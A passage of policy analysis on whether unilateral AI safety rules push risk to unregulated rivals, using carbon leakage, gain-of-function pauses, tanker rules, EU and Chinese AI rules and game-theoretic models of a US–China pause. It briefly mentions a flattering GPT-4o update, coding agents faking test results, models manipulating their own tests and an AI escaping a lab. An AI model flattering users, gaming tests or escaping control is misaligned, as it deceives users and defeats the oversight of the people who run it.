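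A release delay can reduce the danger from a rival that the rule does not bind, because the rival reaches dangerous capabilities later and everyone, including the rival, has more time for safety work.

### If the follower depends less on the leader

New defences against copying could change these estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are extracting training data. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that this has cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies assessed their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

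Some ways around these protections already exist. Resellers in China provide access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a customer can see what an AI agent does to their files even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and run the code to check that it works. MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

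Better defences would lengthen the American lead but make China's speed depend less on America's. Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate increases the time a rival needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, total risk falls from 29% to 18%. With better defences, a release delay would slow China less, because Chinese labs would already be learning less from each new model.

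In the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend several measures, including closing gaps in chip controls, countering distillation and protecting model weights from theft. They also want any near-term policy to avoid putting more cautious countries at a systematic disadvantage. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate against distillation, though it describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique.

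China could also become less dependent by using its chips more efficiently than American labs do. ChinaTalk's author doubts that this explains much of its progress so far. Labs with more computing power can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect labs with less to find better methods first, and American labs can also copy Chinese discoveries. However, Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes a White House memorandum's claim that models made by unauthorised distillation cannot match the full performance of the originals, citing the hacking ability of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

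The closer China gets to the United States, the less an American slowdown would slow China. In the simple version of Gan's equation, halving the gap raises the share of progress that comes from the follower's own research from about a fifth to about a third. If the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. If the two countries were level, the follower would have nothing to learn from the leader and would continue at the same speed, as people who fear a one-sided rule expect.

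China could also speed up its own research without acquiring more chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an earlier analysis that put China three to six months behind, notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies. By its estimate, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs divided, China could catch up or take the lead.

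## Danger that moves to those the rule does not cover

A safety rule can also push dangerous work elsewhere without changing who wins the race. A developer might train its models in a country that requires no tests, or its customers might switch to an untested model. Economists have studied this displacement most closely in climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can move emissions to another.

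### Carbon leakage

Suppose a steelmaker has to pay for its carbon dioxide emissions and its foreign competitors do not. It raises its prices, and some customers buy foreign steel instead. When it needs a new mill, it may build in a country without a carbon price. Emissions then fall at home and rise abroad.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* pools 25 modelling studies, whose estimates of the leakage rate range from −8% to 90% and average 27%. At the average rate, a scheme that cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home causes 27 extra tonnes elsewhere, so global emissions still fall by 73 tonnes.

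The same review finds that, once schemes had started, they had no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, or on companies shifting emissions to their own plants outside a scheme. But new investment did move. Companies under China's pilot schemes invested more in places outside them, even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, companies also cut emissions at plants that the local schemes did not cover.

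*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu) estimates leakage rates for 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median is about 3%, but the average is 14% because some industries leak much more, especially basic metals and industries in small open economies. French import records also suggest that trade responds. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) finds that the share of carbon-priced products bought from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points after the EU's scheme began. That figure describes where companies buy, so it isn't a leakage rate.

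One reason most leakage rates are well below 100% is that a company can respond to a carbon price by making its production cleaner instead of moving it. Suppose a mill emits 100 tonnes. It loses a tenth of its sales to a foreign mill that emits 1.5 times as much per tonne of steel, and it makes the rest of its production 20% cleaner. Its emissions fall by 28 tonnes, to 72, while the foreign mill's rise by 15. The leakage rate is 15/28, or 54%. If the mill had lost the same sales without becoming cleaner, the rate would have been 150%.

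The low rates may also reflect weak rules. For years the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free emission allowances, so they had little reason to leave. The studies also miss some leakage. Company-level data cannot show leakage through lower world fuel prices, and many models ignore investment abroad because they assume that capital cannot move.

Leakage is higher for electricity than for most goods, because power companies can import it over existing lines. In one model in the review, leakage from California's scheme is 45%. In another, it is 42% in the electricity sector, but the total could exceed 100% if American power plants switch from coal to gas and the unused coal is exported. AI services are more like electricity than steel in this respect, since customers can buy them from another country over the internet.

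### The EU's border charge

The EU now tries to reduce leakage by charging for the emissions embedded in certain imports of iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism has applied in full since 1 January 2026, while the EU gradually withdraws free allowances from its own producers, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. Companies that import at least 50 tonnes of covered goods a year must declare the emissions and hand over certificates to cover them. The first deadline is 30 September 2027, according to ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*. Importers can deduct carbon prices that the producer has already paid abroad, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*.

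In the modelling studies, border charges and similar measures lower the leakage rate by about nine percentage points, which is useful but well short of the 27% average. A charge on imports does not help European companies that lose customers outside Europe or stop fuel from becoming cheaper elsewhere.

Importers can also avoid the charge, for example if a foreign manufacturer turns taxed steel into untaxed screws before shipping. A provisional deal of 1 December 2026 would extend the charge to 417 types of processed goods from 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*.

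The deal also addresses "resource shuffling", which is harder to detect. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes a producer with both clean and dirty plants that exports the clean plants' output to the EU and changes nothing else. Europe's imports look cleaner, but global emissions stay the same. An AI developer could similarly sell a carefully tested model in a country that requires tests while using or selling a more dangerous one elsewhere.

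### Research on dangerous pathogens

Experiments on dangerous viruses resemble frontier AI more closely than steelmaking does, because one accident in any laboratory could cause a catastrophe. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for new gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, meaning experiments that could reasonably be expected to make the viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. It stopped 21 projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed to continue. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing such proposals case by case.

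The pause applied to researchers based on who funded their work, regardless of where they did it. It covered a laboratory in Rotterdam that had American funding. An American laboratory with private money could legally continue, although the government asked everyone to stop voluntarily.

Nobody seems to have counted how much of the work moved, but at least some of it was put on hold instead. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in both Wisconsin and Tokyo, later got approval to resume the American bird flu project that he had stopped in 2014. The Rotterdam laboratory also got approval. These are only two cases, and they don't show what researchers elsewhere did with their own governments' money.

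The pause did not send NIH-funded coronavirus research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though critics sometimes cite that research as evidence that the danger moved to China. The grant began months before the pause. NIH officials later questioned whether the pause covered some of the planned experiments, and let them proceed on condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew much faster than the original. The case does show how hard it is to supervise dangerous research abroad.

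A US executive order of 5 May 2025 tries to keep dangerous gain-of-function research from moving abroad or to American laboratories without federal funding. It ends federal funding for this research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspends federal funding for it in the United States until the government adopts a stricter policy, and calls for a plan to control American research that receives no federal money. Foreign governments can still pay for the same experiments in their own laboratories.

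This kind of research is difficult to move because it needs a high-security laboratory, permits, trained staff and funding. A virologist who loses a grant can often study something safer instead. But even a little displacement could matter if the new laboratory is less careful. If three of ten banned experiments move to laboratories where accidents are three times as likely, the leakage rate is 90%.

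### Whether AI development and use move

There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its research to escape a safety rule, though companies have hinted that they might leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

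The American state laws give developers little reason to move. Moving a research staff would cost far more than writing the required reports. New York's law also covers developers that only deploy a model in the state, so to avoid it a developer would have to give up its customers there as well as its offices. A limit on the computing power used for research would be a stronger reason to leave, because it could delay a developer's progress by months.

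Start-ups may relocate more readily because they have fewer staff and less equipment. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, the year the United States began restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies. The move suggests that a young company will change countries when rules threaten its funding, although the American restriction was not a safety rule.

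A developer can move its computing abroad more easily than its staff, because it can rent chips in another country without relocating anyone. Chinese labs already do this with chips that American export controls keep out of China. Existing data centres stay where they are, but developers build new ones every year and can choose where to put them, as manufacturers do with new factories. Developers could therefore avoid a rule that applied only to chips in one country, but not one that bound the company wherever it rented chips.

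Developers elsewhere also need the means to do the displaced work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. If they are right, more countries will be able to host such work, but that would not show that American developers would want to move there.

Users can switch fastest. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked access in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around half for two working days, then recovered, while use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. People using these tools were probably trying to reach ChatGPT, so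 the case shows how easily people evade a local block, but not whether they would choose a more dangerous model.

Open-weight models give users another way to avoid a rule. A user can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy and keep using it even if the developer later withdraws the model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Most customers rarely make dangerous requests, so a closed model's refusal of them would give these customers little reason to switch. The people most likely to switch are those the safeguards are meant to stop.

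Suppose new safeguards on closed models turn away 100 would-be attackers. If 80 of them switch to an open-weight model and each is half as likely to succeed with it as with a closed one, the leakage rate is 40%. If they are equally likely to succeed with either, the rate is 80%. It could exceed 100% only if attackers were more likely to succeed with the open-weight model, perhaps because nobody monitors what they do on their own computers. Open-weight models will improve, so much of the safeguards' benefit may be a few extra months to prepare defences.

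### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) uses a formal model to show that a weak safety rule can leave an AI product less safe than no rule would. The two companies in the model contribute to the same product and are not rivals. One develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as health care.

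The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one company or both. The general developer then builds a model, choosing how much to invest in safety and in performance. The specialist can increase either but cannot reduce it. The companies then sell the product and share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

In the paper's basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x². Each company adds safety until its marginal cost, 2x, equals the 0.5 it receives from each extra unit. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Performance works the same way, and the safety rules considered below do not change it.

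Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. If the general developer does no safety work, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 before it can sell the product. The general developer then gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, without spending anything on safety. If it kept investing 0.25, it would get half of 0.5, or 0.25, minus a cost of 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875. So it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

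Without the rule, the general developer would lose money by doing this. The specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue from safety would be 0.125. The rule changes the developer's incentives by guaranteeing that the specialist will make up the difference.

According to the model's formulas, a safety minimum that applies only to the specialist backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum below that range has no effect, and one above it makes the product safer even if the general developer contributes nothing to safety.

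| Required safety | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Product's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Specialist: 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Specialist: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Specialist: 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| General developer: 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| General developer: 0.10; specialist: 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| General developer: 0.30; specialist: 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
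| General developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The specialist's minimum applies to the finished product, including the general developer's contribution, so setting minimums for both companies doesn't always prevent the problem. If the minimums are 0.10 for the general developer and 0.45 for the specialist, the general developer can still cut back to 0.10 and leave the rest to the specialist.

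A rule on the general developer alone never backfires in this model. In the example, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives, so extra safety in the general model reaches the finished product in full.

Strong rules on both companies can make both better off, because each can invest more without worrying that the other will do less. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company's profit, including what it earns from performance, rises from 0.375 to about 0.44. The companies could not achieve this by agreement, because the specialist acts last and would gain by adding only 0.25. The general developer would expect this and invest less too.

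Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfire also occurs with other numbers. If costs have this general quadratic form and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak safety minimum for the specialist will backfire, even if safety work makes performance somewhat more expensive. In their simulations, backfire still occurs when the companies negotiate the revenue split after learning the rule.

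The laws on frontier developers in California and New York bind the general developer, and in this model such rules never backfire. A rule that bound only the specialists, such as hospitals or banks that adapt AI systems, would be more worrying, especially if it required slightly less than they already do. The model assumes, however, that the specialist can make up for any neglect by the general developer. In practice, a hospital cannot repair poor security at the company that trained the system. If the specialist could not meet the minimum alone, the general developer would have less to gain by cutting back on safety, because there might be no product to sell.

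The mechanism does not apply directly to rivals, because a regulated company doesn't have to repair its competitor's product. If a law made OpenAI test its models more thoroughly, Google's models would be no safer, so Google could not use the law to save money on its own tests. Something similar could happen if the regulated company developed defences that protect everyone, for instance against AI hacking, because rivals might rely on those defences and spend less on their own. Laufer and his co-authors leave competition between several general developers or specialists for later research.

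### What makes leakage large or small

The steel example can be turned into a general formula. Let m be the share of dangerous work that moves beyond the rule's reach, and a the fraction by which the rule reduces the danger of the work that stays. Let k be how dangerous the moved work is in its new place, relative to its danger before the rule. If all the work that leaves continues elsewhere, the leakage rate is

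mk / (m + a(1 − m)).

It exceeds 100% only if

k > 1 + a(1 − m)/m.

For AI, a rule raises total risk under approximately the same condition, provided that any developer's system can cause the catastrophe and the risks are small and independent. Suppose a rule halves the danger of the work that stays. If a tenth of the work leaves, the rule backfires only if that work becomes more than 5.5 times as dangerous. If half of the work leaves, the threshold falls to 1.5 times.

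The share of the danger that moves depends partly on how many places the rule covers and which ones. In the climate models, bringing another 10% of the world's emissions into a scheme lowers the leakage rate by almost five percentage points. In one study in the review, leakage caused by lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts. An AI rule that covered the United States would cover most of the leading labs' computing power, so few other places would have enough chips to take over much of their work.

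Stricter rules do not necessarily leak more. In the models, higher carbon prices are not associated with higher leakage rates, possibly because they also encourage companies to use cleaner methods. A strict AI safety rule may likewise raise both m and a in the formula, so it could drive away more developers than a weak rule and still leak less.

Leakage can also grow over time. Manufacturers rarely abandon a working factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere. AI developers replace their chips and build new data centres much more often than steelmakers build mills, so a location-based rule that causes little movement in its first year could cause much more within a few years. A rule meant to last only through a short dangerous period would give developers less time to move.

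## How a rule on some comes to bind others

A rule backfires only if the rival stays dangerous, and in most of the calculations so far the rival never improves its own safety measures. A modest improvement can reverse the result. In the example where only the winner's system matters, a strong rule that cut the leader's chance of arriving first from 0.80 to 0.35 raised total risk from 0.22 to 0.23. If the rival then adopts some of the same safeguards and its own risk falls from 0.30 to 0.25, total risk becomes 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.25, or just under 0.20, which is lower than the 0.22 without the rule.

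A rival might adopt safeguards because it wants to sell in the regulated market or because it copies the leader. Its own government might also regulate it, either for domestic reasons or as part of a deal.

### Oil tankers and port entry

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990. The law required newly ordered tankers carrying oil to American ports to have a double hull, which has a second steel skin so that a hole in the outer one does not release the cargo. It also phased out older single-hulled tankers between 1995 and 2015.

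No international rule required double hulls at the time, so the requirement was unilateral. But it applied to any tanker that called at an American port, whatever flag it flew. The United States was the world's largest oil importer, and a tanker lasts about 25 years. An owner who ordered a single-hulled ship would have given up the American trade for most of the ship's life.

The United States then asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, to adopt the same requirement. In March 1992 its members agreed that large tankers ordered from July 1993 must have a double hull or a design that the IMO considered equally protective. The US rule on new ships had become international in less than three years.

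Old ships took much longer. The international timetable for retiring them was looser than the American one, and in 2000 the European Commission warned that tankers too old for American ports would start working in Europe. A 25-year-old single-hulled tanker, the Erika, had broken up off Brittany the previous December. Single-hulled tankers were still common everywhere, so the wreck isn't evidence that the American rule had pushed old ships to Europe. European governments pressed for a faster timetable. The IMO agreed to one in 2001 and tightened it again in 2003, after the Prestige sank off Spain, with 2010 as the main deadline.

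The American rule threatened to push dangerous ships towards other countries, which helped persuade those countries to ban the ships too. But the process took about 20 years. A country with a lead of months in AI could lose it long before a similar process finished.

### California and Brussels

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a similar process, which he called the California effect. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level and let California set stricter ones again. By 1994 twelve eastern states had asked to adopt California's newer limits. A company that has paid to comply with a rule also gains if its competitors have to pay too. Vogel found that German carmakers, for example, had reason to support stricter limits in Europe because they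 already built cleaner cars for the American market.

However, California needed federal permission to set its own car rules. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking that permission for the state's newest rules. Congress could similarly override the state laws on frontier AI.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect. She argues that companies follow a jurisdiction's rules worldwide if its market is large, its regulators are capable and its rules are strict. The rules must also govern something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and a single worldwide standard must be cheaper for the company than several. The EU's border charge on carbon also relies on access to a large market, but it charges importers instead of telling foreign factories how to operate.

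Some AI safety measures are hard to limit to one region. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If European law makes it test the model for dangerous abilities or protect the weights from theft, everyone benefits, because there is no separate European model. Content filters, warning labels and release dates are easier to vary by region. The measures that matter most for catastrophic risk are therefore among the hardest to confine to Europe, though a developer can avoid them by not releasing the model there.

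McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, complain that European regulation has led numerous AI companies to withhold models from European consumers. In 2024, for example, Meta held back models that could process images, saying that Europe's regulatory environment was unpredictable. The dispute was largely about data protection, and Meta released the models elsewhere, so European rules did not make the models safer for the rest of the world.

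### What the EU's AI Act has changed

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, wherever they are based. They can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories published that August, though the Act also binds Chinese companies that put models on the European market.

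It is hard to show that any of these companies changed its safety practices worldwide because of the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed. Perhaps the best candidate for such a change came in September 2025, when Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. The code, finished two months earlier, lists manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. But Google DeepMind presented the addition as a result of its own research, and may have made it anyway. For companies that already had frameworks, the code's main effect may be to make their promises harder to drop.

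The EU has also come under pressure to relax its rules. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked it to pause the AI Act for two years. In September, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. The EU then postponed those rules, some from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

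The EU postponed the rules partly for fear of falling behind the United States and China, so foreign competition can weaken a one-sided rule before it changes conduct abroad. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, and the EU might have delayed the rules for that reason alone. The delay did not apply to the separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which are most relevant to catastrophic accidents.

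### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that one careful company can improve the others. If a leading developer shows that it can afford safety measures and that customers value them, its competitors will feel pressure to match it. The company calls this a race to the top.

Competition seems to work this way for faults that customers notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them. A business whose coding agent fakes test results can switch to a competitor's. But customers cannot see how well a company protects its weights or how thoroughly it tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons. They would also bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have little reason to pay more to a company that works harder to prevent one.

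The spread of safety frameworks shows how slow imitation can be. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed after three months, Google DeepMind after eight, and Meta after 17. The full-speed race in Gan's scenario lasts only 18 months, so a safeguard that spread this slowly would reach the last company when the race was almost over.

Meta had also promised governments that it would publish a framework, so its framework was not purely imitation. It was one of 16 companies that made this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with a deadline of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit and might have taken even longer without the deadline.

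Companies can imitate each other more quickly when the public is watching. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Altman pledged to match this just after Amodei announced it. Pledging is much easier than giving evaluators real access, however, so his quick reply is weak evidence of how soon OpenAI's practice will change.

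Critics of the race to the top accept that it improves some companies' conduct but deny that it can replace regulation, because nothing forces the least careful company to join. In Polborn's model, total risk depends only on the least restricted system, so it would not fall if every company except the one with that system became safer. If the risks from different systems instead add up, each company that copies a safeguard reduces the total. Companies can also copy a rival's lax practices, and some openly reserve the right in their frameworks to relax their safeguards if a rival does without them.

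### What Chinese rules already require

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to follow the Interim Measures for such services. If a service can influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots, the company must submit it for a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

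In one respect this is stricter than the American state laws, which do not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. But the assessment is mostly about what a chatbot says. Developers have to test for content that threatens the state or the Communist Party, discrimination, and privacy violations. The measures do not cover research or systems used only inside a company, so they do little about accidents during training.

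Tests of Chinese models suggest that these rules leave important gaps. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a rival government and the models are now old, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

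Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to have dedicated safety teams and to test their models by attacking them. One Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments, but it did not publish a framework by the Paris deadline.

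Chinese law is therefore only a weak reason to expect a lower s, the rival's risk in the earlier formulas. It may be more valuable because it already lets the government delay a release. If Beijing decided to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, it could add the tests to an approval that companies already need.

### Whether acting first helps a later deal

One objection to acting first is that a country gives up something it could have traded. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a deal in which two countries pause their development. Before the cost of monitoring, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. The figures are illustrative, but any payoffs in this order give each country a reason to advance whatever the other does.

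If the United States keeps racing until there is a deal, China's payoff is 1.0 if it races and 2.5 if it signs. If the United States promises to stay paused whatever happens, China gets 3.2 by advancing and has no reason to sign. An ordinary safety requirement gives up much less bargaining power than that promise, because it slows developers only a little and Congress can repeal it. A requirement that lapsed if China refused to negotiate would preserve even more of that power.

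McBride and Thierer think restraint is a mistake even with a treaty. They argue that authoritarian countries will not keep to an agreement and that any country cheats when its security is at stake, so rivals would use American restraint to catch up or overtake. They also doubt that inspectors could check compliance, because AI lacks the scarce, bulky components that make nuclear weapons easier to monitor. This objection is weaker for frontier models, which need huge numbers of advanced chips in large data centres, although inspectors could find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing than to locate them.

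Acting first may also make an agreement easier to carry out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo says that before the two governments can warn each other about AI incidents, each must require its own companies to report them, as the California and New York laws do. A company that already reports incidents and admits auditors would also have less to change under a treaty.

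Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten limits on trade, so that China would lose more by refusing than by signing. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that did not join, is a precedent of sorts.

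In Gan's game, a trade threat would also help prevent cheating. If it took 0.3 off China's payoff whenever China refused or broke a deal, the model's formulas imply that inspectors would need about 3.6 months in which to catch a Chinese violation, instead of 6.9. This assumes that China believes the United States would carry out the threat and would lift the limits if China complied.

The second assumption is doubtful, because the United States already limits chip sales to stay ahead. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it also restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An economist quoted there said China needed to stop the spiral of export controls, so Beijing might value relief from them highly. But US Treasury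 Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can still buy under licence, because it wants to build its own. If China succeeds, the threat of withholding American chips will be less effective.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a narrower deal. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks two countries can cooperate without trusting each other if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences for the cheater. The U.S. and China would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their own tests, or an unusual rise in computing power. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, specified development work would slow or stop before anyone built the dangerous system.

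American labs would probably see most of these signs first, because they are ahead. If each country had to slow down only when its own developers saw a warning, the United States would slow down alone, late in development. That resembles the monthly risk ceiling that backfired in Gan's main version. To avoid this, both countries would have to slow down when either saw a warning. China might then object that the agreement kept it in second place, as Goldstein and Salib expect.

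### Why a pause agreement may not last

Gan finds that an agreement to pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, even if both countries obey it. During the pause, both stop improving their models and continue safety research, but they also keep installing chips. A country that cheats in the second year can therefore move faster than one that cheats at the start.

In his example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. If it resumed 12 months into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and if it resumed after 24 months, it would need 5.7. By then the visible gap between the countries' models would be the same, but the leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and restart.

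If the leader discovers the cheating in time, both countries go back to racing and the cheater gets 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. Let p be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32%. The less time there is, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach 32%. At month 24 it has to find cheating at about twice the monthly rate needed at the start, and Gan assumes that this costs twice as much. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains from pausing together instead of racing. The cost reaches this limit once the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

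The date moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
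| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot begin |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

A one-sided slowdown before the negotiations could therefore make a later agreement harder to reach. If the slowdown shrinks the American lead, a Chinese violation would take less time to succeed. If the two countries were level and any lead gave a decisive advantage, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Two level countries could start an agreement only if a cheater needed a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage.

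But a stronger American position does not always help. If the United States expected to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the agreement would last only until month 10.8, because China would gain less from surviving under a deal and have more reason to cheat. This partly supports Goldstein and Salib's view that China must benefit from an agreement.

An agreement could also limit new chips, since growing computing power shortens the follower's catch-up time. In the model, that time would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing. Inspectors may find it easier to count chips than to work out what researchers are doing with them, but both countries would lose commercial sales under a limit.

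The 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating only because the model's governments decide by their average gains. A government that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the deal. The example also assumes that governments see a moderate danger. With the 75% risk used elsewhere in Gan's scenario, the leader would at first fear a race too much to restart, even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

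### The US–China talks so far

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could make Chinese models safer even if neither country had to use them.

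The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November added little that would bind a developer. Trump said he and Xi both saw minimal safeguards as a good thing, but when reporters asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

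The United States and China scheduled another session of their AI talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

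None of these understandings limits how fast either country develops AI or requires a test before release. A working incident channel could still help. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning could keep the accident from looking like an act of war.

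## Company commitments that depend on what rivals do

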